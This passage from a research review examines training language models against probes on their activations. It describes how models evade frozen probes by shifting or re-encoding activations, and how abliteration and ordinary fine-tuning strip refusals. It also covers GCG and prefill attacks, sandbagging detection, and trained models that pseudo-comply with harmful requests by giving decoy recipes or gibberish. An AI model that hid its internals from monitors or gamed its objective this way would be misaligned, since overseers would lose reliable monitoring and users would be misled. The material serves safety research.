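New linear probes nevertheless had great trouble finding s after the second block, even though they only had to tell clearly high values from clearly low ones, an easier task than the training probe's. A logistic probe had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe based on the difference between the two class means also did badly. In later layers, the logistic probe recovered quickly and the difference-of-means probe eventually became almost perfect. Changing the activation along the difference of means at layer 4 also steered the outputs, as one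 would expect if the network was still using s.

The late probes show that the penalty changed the form of s at the second block without removing it from the computation. The later blocks get all their information about s from the activation they receive, so together with a late probe they form a very accurate non-linear classifier of the second block's activations.

Networks also sometimes hid s at other values of λ, up to some limit, when they were wider, or when the probe was at a different layer. These runs were exploratory, so they don't establish how the outcome changes as λ increases. In principle, a large enough λ should favour erasing s. Erasing it would add at least 0.013 to the task loss, but the total loss would still fall if this increase were smaller than λ times the reduction in L_probe. Penalising probes at several layers made hiding harder, and those networks reached a worse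 trade-off between doing the task and avoiding the probes than networks with one probed layer.

### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of the shift applies to any network trained against a linear probe that stays frozen for the whole run. The limit on refitting also applies, because a linear probe can't detect a distinction that leaves the class means equal, however often the trainer refits it. Language models contain blocks much like those in the toy network, so they could in principle represent a property non-linearly and decode it later.

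It is much less clear whether training would lead language models to hide information from a probe in this way. The toy network needed s to do its task well, so it could lower the probe loss only by hiding s or by doing the task worse. A language model can often switch to an acceptable answer that may not need the activations the probe penalises. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training against model internals, suggests that this helps explain why studies of probe penalties disagree. Evasion is more likely when the model has no honest way to get a high reward, or when the honest way is hard to find.

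The toy network also learned the task at the same time as the non-linear encoding that hid the property from the probe. A language model already has its representations when training against a probe begins, and the retain loss discourages changes to its outputs on acceptable text. To adopt a non-linear encoding, it would need coordinated changes to the layers before the probe and the later layers that use the property. A uniform shift requires much less change, so the two-dimensional example is a better guide to what a short fine-tuning run is likely to do.

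The gradient in the toy experiment passed directly through the probe, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in which the probe's score only lowers a reward. It also provides little evidence about larger classifiers, such as the 14-layer one in LIRA, which could learn to detect many encodings that a linear probe misses. The experimenter left open how hard it would be to hide a variable from a non-linear probe, and whether a full-sized language model would learn to hide one even from a linear probe.

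## Frozen and refitted probes compared on harmful and dishonest answers

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides the most direct evidence of how a full-sized language model, as opposed to the toy network, responds to a probe penalty. It compares probes that stay frozen throughout training with probes that the trainer keeps refitting. The researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give fewer harmful or dishonest answers, using the probe as the only signal of what to avoid. Models trained against a frozen probe mostly kept giving harmful answers, while those trained against a refitted probe mostly stopped, though they rarely did so by refusing.

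### Starting models and labelled answers

The harmfulness experiment required models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 already did, because its developers gave it no moderation mechanism. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally refuses, so the researchers first removed its refusals by "abliteration", a technique that builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The method in that paper takes the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removes this direction from the activations at every layer and token. Chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them after this change. For the honesty experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

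The researchers trained the harmfulness probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, drawn independently from the public *BeaverTails* collection. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built that collection by putting provocative questions to an older model, Alpaca-7B, and asking crowdworkers to label each question and answer together, so a safe answer to a dangerous question counts as safe. This suits training on unpaired data because both sets answer the same kind of provocative question, and a probe that only detects dangerous topics would separate them badly.

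The labels are noisy. Crowdworkers agreed only about 82 per cent of the time on whether an answer was safe. This may be partly why the best linear probes on the original models reached an AUROC of only 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama.

### The training step

At each step, the model writes answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight benign instructions, which come from separate collections. The trainer scores the activation of every answer token at layer 19 and changes the model to lower

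L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × average of KL(P₀ ‖ P)

The retain loss uses 16 ordinary exchanges per step from a fixed pool of 1,000. Its weight β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. The probe minimizes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz), where y is +1 for a token from a harmful answer and −1 for one from a benign answer. Setting y to −1 gives max(0, 1 + z), so the suppression loss is the probe's loss with every token relabelled as benign.

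Training keeps the words of an answer fixed once the model has written them, so the gradient of the suppression loss changes how the model represents that answer, and no term directly raises the probability of a safer one. Behaviour can still change because the model computes each next token from these activations. At the next step, the updated model writes new answers, and harmless ones will tend to score low on the probe.

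The researchers trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the model's original ones) in every layer, so the layers after the probe could learn to compensate for a shift in the activations. LIRA, by contrast, keeps its later layers frozen. Each run lasted at most 50 steps, or 800 answers.

The LIRA paper left open how much the form of the suppression loss matters. In a side experiment on Mistral, the researchers replaced the hinge loss with cross-entropy and got almost the same balance between harmfulness and general ability. Both losses have large gradients on high-scoring tokens, so the result doesn't cover a loss such as the classifier's probability, whose gradient nearly vanishes on those tokens.

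### One probe or sixteen

The researchers trained models against a single linear probe and also against a set of 16 probes at the same layer. The 16-probe design comes from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). An activation counts as benign only if every probe classifies it as benign. The benign region is a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, and each probe supplies one flat side.

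A polytope can separate classes that no single flat boundary can. Suppose benign texts have a value of 0 on some coordinate h₁, while harmful texts have either 3 or −3. Two probes suffice:

z₁ = h₁ − 1.5 and z₂ = −h₁ − 1.5

At 0, both scores are −1.5 and the text passes. At 3, the first probe scores 1.5 and flags the text, and at −3 the second does. In training, every probe must pass benign tokens, but each harmful token is assigned to just one probe, which must flag it, so the probes can specialise. Chen and colleagues found that different sides of their polytope came to detect different kinds of harm, although the labels were only "safe" or "unsafe".

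In the main version, the probes take as input the output of a small non-linear layer, ReLU(Eh + e), which sets negative values to zero. The suppression loss sums the penalties from all 16 probes. For example, a token that scores 2, −0.5 and −3 on three probes would add 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 to the loss.

The polytope may not be a better detector. Chen and colleagues reported 91.2 per cent accuracy for their polytope on Llama 2 7B, and 97.3 per cent for an ordinary small network with as many parameters. On the models in the training study, the single probe and the polytope separated harmful from benign activations about equally well. Mistral reached much the same trade-off with anything from 1 to 64 probes in the polytope, and the single linear probe came close to it.

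### Three ways to maintain the probe

In the frozen regime, the trainer fits the probe once, before the run. In the continuously updated regime, the trainer keeps training the probe from its current weights after every model update, for 2,000 steps if it is a single probe and 500 if it is a polytope. In the retrained regime, the trainer fits a new probe from scratch after every model update. As in LIRA's alternating loop, the probe in the last two regimes stays frozen only while the model takes one step.

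Each refit uses the same 1,500 labelled answers, which the trainer runs through the changed model to get new activations. The probe therefore reflects how the model now represents Alpaca's old answers, but it is never trained on labelled examples of what the model has since begun to write. If training led the model to a new kind of harmful answer, the probe could detect it only by its resemblance to the old ones.

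Refitting the continuously updated polytope changes its 16 probes but not the matrix E, so part of this classifier stays frozen for the whole run. A model could in principle evade the classifier by moving its activations to where the non-linear layer outputs only zeros, and refitting the probes could not correct this. There is no sign in the results that this happened.

### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

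The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed because earlier measures counted any answer without a refusal as harmful. A language model acts as judge. It decides whether the answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

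score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If an answer doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness, its score is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish, because it is no more useful to a criminal than a refusal. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the method's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average.

StrongREJECT is a good measure of how dangerous an answer is but not of its quality, because a score near 0 could mean a polite refusal, a change of subject or a list of random words.

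### Harmfulness under each regime

Against frozen probes, the suppression loss reached zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. Refitted probes brought the score down much further.

For the final comparison, the researchers chose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run. They considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95 per cent of the original model's average result on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and chose the one with the lowest score on 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They then tested each one on 40 prompts from a different collection, ClearHarm, under three conditions: the prompt alone, the prompt with a suffix from GCG (an automatic search for added tokens that make a compliant opening likely), and the prompt with the answer already begun in compliant words (a prefill attack).

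| Probe during training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefill | Llama, direct | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Single, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Single, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Single, retrained | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
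| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

On direct requests, models trained against a frozen probe scored 0.53 or higher, while those trained against a refitted probe scored 0.22 or lower. Training against the single frozen probe still helped somewhat, lowering Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.53.

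Gaps of 0.15 between the refitting methods mean little, but the gap between frozen and refitted probes is mostly much larger. For Llama, retraining from scratch beat continuous updating with the single probe but lost to it with the polytope, which suggests chance more than a real difference between the two schedules. When the researchers scored what should be the same checkpoints on the same 40 prompts for another test, Llama got 0.35 instead of 0.22 with the updated single probe, and 0.38 instead of 0.22 with the retrained polytope.

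The GCG suffix is supposed to be an attack, but it lowered the scores of both starting models, from 0.73 to 0.52 and from 0.76 to 0.34. These models already complied without the suffix, so it could only interfere with their answers. Souly and colleagues had found that other jailbreaks also tended to make models less capable as they made them more compliant. An attacker would use whichever approach works best, so the highest score in each row is the most informative.

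### The shift, measured

The researchers tracked the frozen probe's average score on harmful and benign answers during the run. Both averages fell together. The harmful average crossed the boundary, so the probe stopped flagging harmful answers, but the two groups stayed as separable as before. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five steps shows the whole distribution moving in the direction opposite to the probe's weight vector, the same uniform shift as in the two-dimensional example.

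A probe can also become less accurate when training does not target it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that learned to code by reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward. The performance of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. But there is no particular reason to expect ordinary drift to move both groups in the direction that lowers the probe's score. Both moved that way in the harmfulness runs, most likely because of the suppression loss.

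The refitted probes behaved differently, with weight vectors that rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions. At 90 degrees, a probe's new direction has no component along its original one. The researchers infer that the probes were following a harmfulness direction that moved as the model changed.

Refitting itself may cause some of the rotation. Activations in these models have 4,096 dimensions, and many different directions can separate 1,500 answers about equally well. A probe that trains for another 2,000 steps after every update, or restarts from scratch, could therefore rotate a long way even if the model did not change. Refitting the probe just as often on an unchanged model would show how much of the 90-degree rotation comes from refitting alone.

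### Comparison with preference training

When a trainer has both a good and a bad answer to each prompt, a standard choice is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a prompt x with a preferred answer g and a rejected answer r, its loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(P(g|x) / P₀(g|x)) − ln(P(r|x) / P₀(r|x)) ] )

Each logarithm measures how much more probable the answer is than under the original model, and σ is the logistic function. At the start of training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the value in this comparison, if training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected one's by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.12, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly dominate the update.

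Both answers must belong to the same prompt, and the reason lies in the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues show that any model P is the best possible one for the reward

reward(x, y) = β ln(P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

subject to a KL penalty for moving away from P₀. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is out of reach. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. For answers to different prompts, it would remain.

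To compare the methods fairly, the researchers kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both a harmful and a benign answer. They applied each method to Mistral using the same 500, 750, 1,000 or 5,000 pairs. At the smaller sizes, the probe methods made the model less harmful than DPO did for the same general ability, but DPO matched them at 5,000 pairs. Two methods that adjust activations during generation without changing the model's parameters did worse than the probe methods at every size. One adds a fixed vector pointing from harmful towards benign activations, and the other, from Chen and colleagues, moves an activation back inside the polytope whenever it leaves.

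The attack tests used the unpaired probe runs from the table above. After DPO on 750 pairs, Mistral scored 0.15 on direct requests, but 0.46 under GCG and 0.66 under prefilling. With 5,000 pairs, these scores fell to 0.11, 0.30 and 0.27, still well above the 0.01 to 0.06 from the runs with updated probes.

On the abliterated Llama, DPO on 750 pairs gave the lowest GCG score of any method, 0.03. That score is misleading, because the same model scored 0.52 on direct requests and 0.73 under prefilling. Training on 5,000 pairs didn't lower the direct-request score, which was 0.59.

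The comparison probably favours the probes. Both methods get the same number of labelled answers, but probe training also uses hundreds of further prompts, which the model answers itself, and 1,000 ordinary exchanges for the retain loss. DPO uses only old answers from Alpaca, which the models in training might never have written. Rafailov and colleagues warn about this mismatch and recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers when the pairs come from elsewhere. The paper's description of its DPO runs does not include this step. The result is still encouraging for a developer with a few hundred labelled answers, because probe training needs no pairs.

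### Removing the refusal direction, and ordinary fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to undo the training by abliteration, the method that had originally made Llama compliant. Abliteration raised the direct-request score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. It changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07 on the four models trained against continuously updated probes. It had more effect on the models trained against retrained probes, raising the score by about 0.2 on three of the four.

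This resistance may be due more to the attack than to the models. The program tries 200 ways of deleting directions and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals, so it has almost nothing to reduce in a model that almost never refuses. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* supports this reading. It reports that pushing activations along a refusal direction makes a model refuse without changing its judgement of whether a request is harmful, while pushing along a separate harmfulness direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful. An attack that looked for the harmfulness direction, or for whatever the adapters had changed, might succeed where abliteration failed. GCG and prefilling weren't adapted to the probes either, and the researchers say their tests cannot establish that the models are secure.

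Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to undo the effect of training the Llama models against a classifier. The researchers merged the adapters into the model and trained new ones on 400 benign conversations. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained against the updated polytope, and from 0.08 to 0.91 for the one trained against a retrained single probe. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had learned to refuse through the usual training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, its score reached 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the polytope model.

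So the model could still write harmful answers, and 75 steps of innocuous training made it do so again. The researchers suggest that probe training made only a small update to a model that was already harmful, and that the new training overrode it, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the update is fragile because it is small, and a refusal-trained adapter would be fragile too. Training the DPO models on the same 400 conversations would help test this explanation. Until then, anyone who plans to fine-tune a model further can't assume that the effects of probe training will last.

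### Harmless answers that nobody wanted

Simple rules picked out most of the broken text, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the answers into categories. The selected models trained against updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1 per cent of their answers to harmful requests. Some answers only appeared to comply, which the researchers call pseudo-compliance. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked for a program that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, it wrote a plausible-looking script that called functions such as "startMining" on a standard library and did nothing.

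Other answers changed the subject or became incoherent. When asked for fake customer reviews, one model promised a strategy and then listed the numbers from 1 to 61. A large share of the answers contained disrupted text, especially those from Mistral. In one reply to a request for help driving someone to suicide, Llama called it a wonderful topic and then listed ways to support a person in distress.

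All of this satisfies the objective, because neither loss specifies a good answer to a dangerous request. This is proxy gaming without evasion. The model has mostly stopped producing harmful content, as the developer wanted, but it doesn't give sensible replies instead. If it pretends to comply, it may also mislead people who asked for legitimate reasons, and if it produces broken text, they don't learn why they got no answer.

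Reinterpretations may be so common because the benign class in BeaverTails consists of safe answers to provocative questions. The probe may score a cheerful recipe, given in reply to a question about bombs, much like one of those answers. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* is apparently an earlier version of the work, and its abstract describes a nearly identical experiment. It presents such soft refusals as the natural result of the method.

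The trained models refused at most 6 per cent of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to catch models that refuse too readily. This is weak evidence against excessive caution, because these models rarely refuse even when they should. They might still answer a safe question that sounds dangerous with an irrelevant recipe or string of numbers, which the test would not count as a refusal. The general-ability tests don't rule out some damage either. They comprise only 485 questions, and Llama's accuracy at following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 in both updated runs without failing the 95 per cent requirement.

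### Dishonest answers under pressure

For honesty, the researchers used labelled examples from the part of Liars' Bench (a collection for testing lie detectors) in which models lie because they have been told to. They trained Qwen3-14B for up to 30 steps and summed the probe losses over layers 20 to 35. The paper reports honesty results only for continuously updated probes, so it doesn't show whether a frozen probe would also have failed on this task.

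They tested the result on 100 prompts from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). MASK first puts a model under pressure to misstate a fact, for example by telling it to act as an organisation's press officer. It then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true, so honest mistakes don't count. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, and the honesty score is one minus the share of lies. On a sample of 150 cases, the automatic verdicts matched human labels 86 per cent of the time.

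Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training against the single linear probe, to 0.70 after training against the non-linear polytope, and to 0.75 after training against a linear polytope, with little or no loss of general ability. When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the model trained against the polytope insisted that the animal was real and described the fossils. When cast as a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and asked whether church members had targeted critics, the original model answered "No" and the model trained against the linear probe answered "yes".

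Under the scoring rule, a model could also become more "honest" by dodging the question or producing gibberish, but the researchers didn't find broken or off-topic text in these answers. They say the model improved by challenging false premises or admitting what it had previously concealed, which is much closer to the intended result than anything in the harmfulness experiment. A likely reason is that Qwen already gave the true answer whenever nobody pressed it, so it only had to do the same under pressure, whereas the abliterated Llama had lost its usual way of declining.

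The exact scores are less reliable than the direction of the change. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its honesty score on MASK and reported that same score, so the figures include some luck. The gap between 0.63 and 0.70 is seven prompts. The samples within MASK's six categories are smaller still. For disinformation, honesty was 0.17 before training, 0.50 with the single probe and 0.33 with the polytope. These are all multiples of a sixth, so the category may have contained as few as six prompts.

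It is also unclear how general the new honesty is. Both the training examples and many MASK prompts in effect instruct the model to deceive. Qwen may have learned to disregard such instructions, which is useful but wouldn't necessarily stop it from lying when no prompt calls for it.

### What a fresh probe can still detect

After training, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes to the selected models and tested them on 250 held-out examples per class. In models trained against updated probes, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original values. The researchers tested the frozen and retrained regimes only for harmfulness. Models trained against a single probe had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama under all three regimes. Polytope training lowered it slightly, to 0.84 or 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 or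 0.87 on Llama, with little difference between regimes. Only retraining from scratch made harmfulness harder to detect at some later layers.

The researchers conclude that developers can still monitor a model after this training. That is a fair conclusion for the signals they tested. Linear probes still detected harmfulness, even though training against a non-linear polytope could have pushed it into a form they miss. The result also held on three other collections of harmful and harmless text, where fresh probes reached at least 0.91.

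We can't tell from these figures whether the model changed its behaviour or evaded the probe. The frozen regime gave much the same AUROC because the test used Alpaca's answers, not the trained model's.

A probe may even detect little more than the words themselves. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing passages that reveal a behaviour, such as instructions or reasoning, cut the AUROC of linear probes by 8 to 38 points. For sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, probes reached 0.89 on unfiltered text but only 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. Similarly, when the trained Llama answered one request with a harmless dessert recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

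The dishonesty results have the same weakness. Probes trained on Liars' Bench, where the lies follow instructions to lie, separated honest from dishonest MASK answers with an AUROC of only 0.73 in the original Qwen. The AUROC was 0.72 after training with the single probe and 0.69 after training with the polytope. Training hardly reduced detection, but there was little to reduce, because probes on the original model already ranked a dishonest answer below an honest one more than a quarter of the time.

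## Reducing toxicity with a probe penalty or probe-ranked answers

In the harmfulness and honesty experiments, the gradient passed through the probe. A trainer can avoid this by using the probe only to choose between finished answers. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz tried both approaches on a small model. Ranking answers cut toxicity by more than a third and the gradient penalty made little difference, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

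### Choosing less sycophantic answers

In an earlier study, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to choose answers without training the language model. They started from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. People often like answers that agree with them, so a reward model can reward sycophancy.

They fitted a linear probe to the reward model's activations on about 400 labelled answers. A probe that penalised all agreement would also penalise agreeing that the earth is round. To prevent this, they included factual questions on which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94 per cent of test answers correctly. They then replaced the reward R with

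R − λS

where S is the probe's raw score. They set λ so that, across 32 answers to the same prompt, λS varied three-quarters as much as R on average. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and the scores one of 3, λ would be 0.5.

For the test, a chat model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the program kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often each stated opinion led to a more positive comment than the neutral prompt did. Sycophancy was measured as the difference between the two rates. Another chat model, Starling-LM, had rates of 70 per cent when the user liked the poem and 7 per cent when they disliked it, a gap of 63 points. Over 300 poems, the gap grew with the number of candidates when the program chose by the ordinary reward, but shrank when it chose by the adjusted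 reward.

Neither model's parameters changed, although Wehner and Fritz cite this as a case of penalising a probe during training. The activations therefore couldn't shift in ways that made the probe less accurate, and the only way to exploit it was to select an answer that it misjudged. Choosing among 32 candidates is a mild test of a probe compared with thousands of gradient steps. The test also resembled the probe's labelled examples, 92 of which were comments on poems.

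### A probe fitted to a text classifier's labels

For toxicity, Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the chat version rarely wrote toxic answers. They prompted it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments. A RoBERTa-based text classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic. They fitted each probe to 500 labelled answers, using layer-20 activations averaged over the answer's tokens. About 23 per cent of the model's answers were toxic in later tests, so each probe's training set probably included about 115 toxic examples.

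The probe therefore approximated the text classifier. The same classifier also ranked answers for the baseline and scored every model at the end, so the baseline had the advantage of training on the measure used to evaluate it. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect a probe to do best on toxicity, which is easy to see in text. They chose toxicity as a convenient test case for a method meant for deception and other behaviour that may not show in the text.

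### The penalty on toxic training text

The penalty addresses a practical problem. A developer may want a model to learn the information in unfiltered social media posts without becoming as toxic as the posts. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss

L = −ln P(text) + λp

where p is the probability of "toxic" that the probe assigns to the activation averaged over all tokens in a batch. The probe stayed frozen for the whole run.

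Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic answers on 100 test prompts from 0.22 to 0.38. Adding the penalty at λ = 1 gave 0.35, or three fewer toxic answers, with either one probe or ten. A separate set of runs gave 0.40 without the penalty and 0.37 with it. Raising λ as high as 1,000 didn't solve the problem. The best of the 12 settings tested gave 0.32, still well above the original model's 0.22.

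The objective probably explains much of this. The words of the training text are fixed, and the first term rewards the model for predicting them. The model can therefore lower the penalty only by representing the same toxic words differently, not by writing something more polite. A uniform shift of the activations is enough to lower a frozen probe's score, and a larger λ adds little once p is close to zero. The probe may also have measured the wrong thing, since Wehner and Fritz fitted it to averages over single answers by the model but applied it to averages over batches of human comments.

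### Pairs made from the model's own answers

To use the probe for ranking, Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they took the answer with the lowest probe probability as the preferred one and the answer with the highest as the rejected one. If the five probabilities were 0.81, 0.35, 0.12, 0.55 and 0.09, they would pair the last answer as preferred with the first as rejected, and discard the other three. They then trained the model on 70 per cent of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

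This produces response pairs without matched prompts, because both answers are random samples from the model. But five answers don't always include both good and bad ones. If 23 per cent of sampled answers are toxic, at least 27 per cent of prompts (0.77⁵) will produce five harmless answers, and the resulting pair only teaches the model to prefer one harmless answer to another. A model that complied with every harmful request would produce only harmful answers to choose from. The method fails for unlearning, because a model that knows a subject can't be expected to answer like one that doesn't.

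Training on pairs ranked by one probe cut the share of toxic answers from 0.23 to 0.14. Ranking with ten probes cut it to 0.15, and ranking with the text classifier cut it to 0.11. The three trained models predicted Wikipedia text about equally well. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.11 is only three answers. Even the drop from 23 toxic answers to 14 has a standard error of about 5.5 answers, assuming the two sets are independent.

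The method can still work despite ranking errors if there are enough pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted a probe to 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On a small Qwen model, the probe's labels matched the original ones for 58 to 75 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Models trained on the probe's labels still consistently beat models trained directly on the 500 labelled pairs. However, their answers already came in pairs, while Wehner and Fritz had to generate theirs.

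### Whether probes could still detect toxicity

After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of three kinds of probe. Training probes were fitted to the original model's activations and used to compute the penalty or rank the answers. Held-out probes were also fitted to the original model's activations but were not used in training. Retrained probes were new classifiers fitted to the trained model's activations.

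| Training | Toxic share | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks | 0.11 | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

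Surprisingly, the retrained probes detected toxicity less well after training with the text classifier (0.770) than after training with a probe, even though the text classifier training involved no probe. A linear probe can do better than 0.770, because the held-out probes were also linear and reached 0.866 on the same model. The retrained probes probably fitted the data badly. If they again had 500 answers to learn from, and 11 per cent were toxic, they had only about 55 toxic examples.

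The measurement may also be noisy. Wehner and Fritz don't report how many answers they used to compute each AUROC. If they used the 100 test answers, only 11 were toxic after training with the text classifier, and the standard error of the 0.770 AUROC is about 0.09. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 would then be about 1.6 standard errors. The remaining toxic answers may also have been unusually hard to classify, because training against the text classifier removes the clearest cases first.

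Wehner and Fritz suggest that in the penalty runs all the probe scores fell but toxic and harmless answers kept their order, so lowering the threshold would restore the probe's accuracy. That may have happened, but it can't explain why the training probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, because AUROC depends only on the order. Either the relevant direction moved slightly, as they also propose, or the difference is noise.

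Using ten probes instead of one brought little benefit. The ensemble didn't reduce toxicity further under either method, and it improved held-out AUROC only after DPO. It also required ten sets of 500 labelled answers. The benefit was small even though the probes differed enough that evading all ten at once should be harder. Their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so moving an activation along one probe's direction changes the score of another probe with an equally long weight vector only a quarter as much, on average. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain a probe afterwards.

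### Why ranking left the probe intact

Wehner and Fritz propose that DPO preserves the probe's accuracy because the model must distinguish preferred from rejected answers, which gives it an incentive to keep the features the probe detects. They argue that training with the text classifier lacks this incentive. But in both cases DPO receives two texts and a label marking the better one, and the probe's activations never enter the loss. Training on the text classifier's rankings equally requires the model to distinguish toxic answers from harmless ones, so the proposed incentive can't explain why the probes did worse in that run.

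A simpler explanation for why the probe still works after training is that Wehner and Fritz ranked all the answers before training began, using the original model's activations. No gradient passed through the probe, and later changes to the activations couldn't alter a label, so the objective didn't reward the model for lowering its probe score on a given text. This explanation fits the training probe's AUROC of 0.977. If it is right, probes should also still work after training with the text classifier, and the 0.770 would have to be due to few examples, noise or harder answers.

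Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, provide a formula that makes the difference precise. Suppose a model writes an answer y with probability P(y), and a trainer penalises it by ρ(z), where z is the probe's score. The gradient of the average penalty is

average of ρ(z) ∇ln P(y) + average of ρ′(z) ∇z

The ρ(z) ∇ln P(y) term changes how often the model writes each answer. The ρ′(z) ∇z term changes an answer's probe score without changing its words, which is what evading the probe requires. The penalty on toxic comments has only the ∇z term because the words are fixed. Ranking answers in advance has no ∇z term.

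Fel and colleagues also tested the ∇z term in reinforcement learning, where models could cheat to earn reward. Letting the gradient pass through the probe made the original probe much less accurate, even when training suppressed the cheating. Without that gradient, the probe remained largely reliable. This comparison is better evidence than the one between DPO and fine-tuning in Wehner and Fritz's study, which also changed the training text and the objective.

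Studies of DPO's effects inside a model also suggest that it can reduce toxicity without erasing the model's representation of toxicity, however the pairs are ranked. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to cut GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's parameters barely changed, including those that promote toxic words. The model had learned to avoid activating those parameters, and Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four models and found that the most toxic neurons accounted for at most 24 per cent of the reduction. The rest came from small changes in activation spread across the network.

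However, DPO doesn't preserve every preference. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models before and after instruction and preference training. On standard datasets, the average activations of preferred and rejected answers were up to 40 per cent further apart after training. On a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse people, they were closer together, and sometimes no difference remained. The first finding gives some support to the idea that training strengthens the distinctions it uses, but this idea should apply equally to training on rankings from a text classifier.

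One could run the same toxic and harmless answers through every trained model and fit each new probe to the same number of examples. This would separate changes in the activations from changes in what the models write. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

### When single answers don't reveal the behaviour

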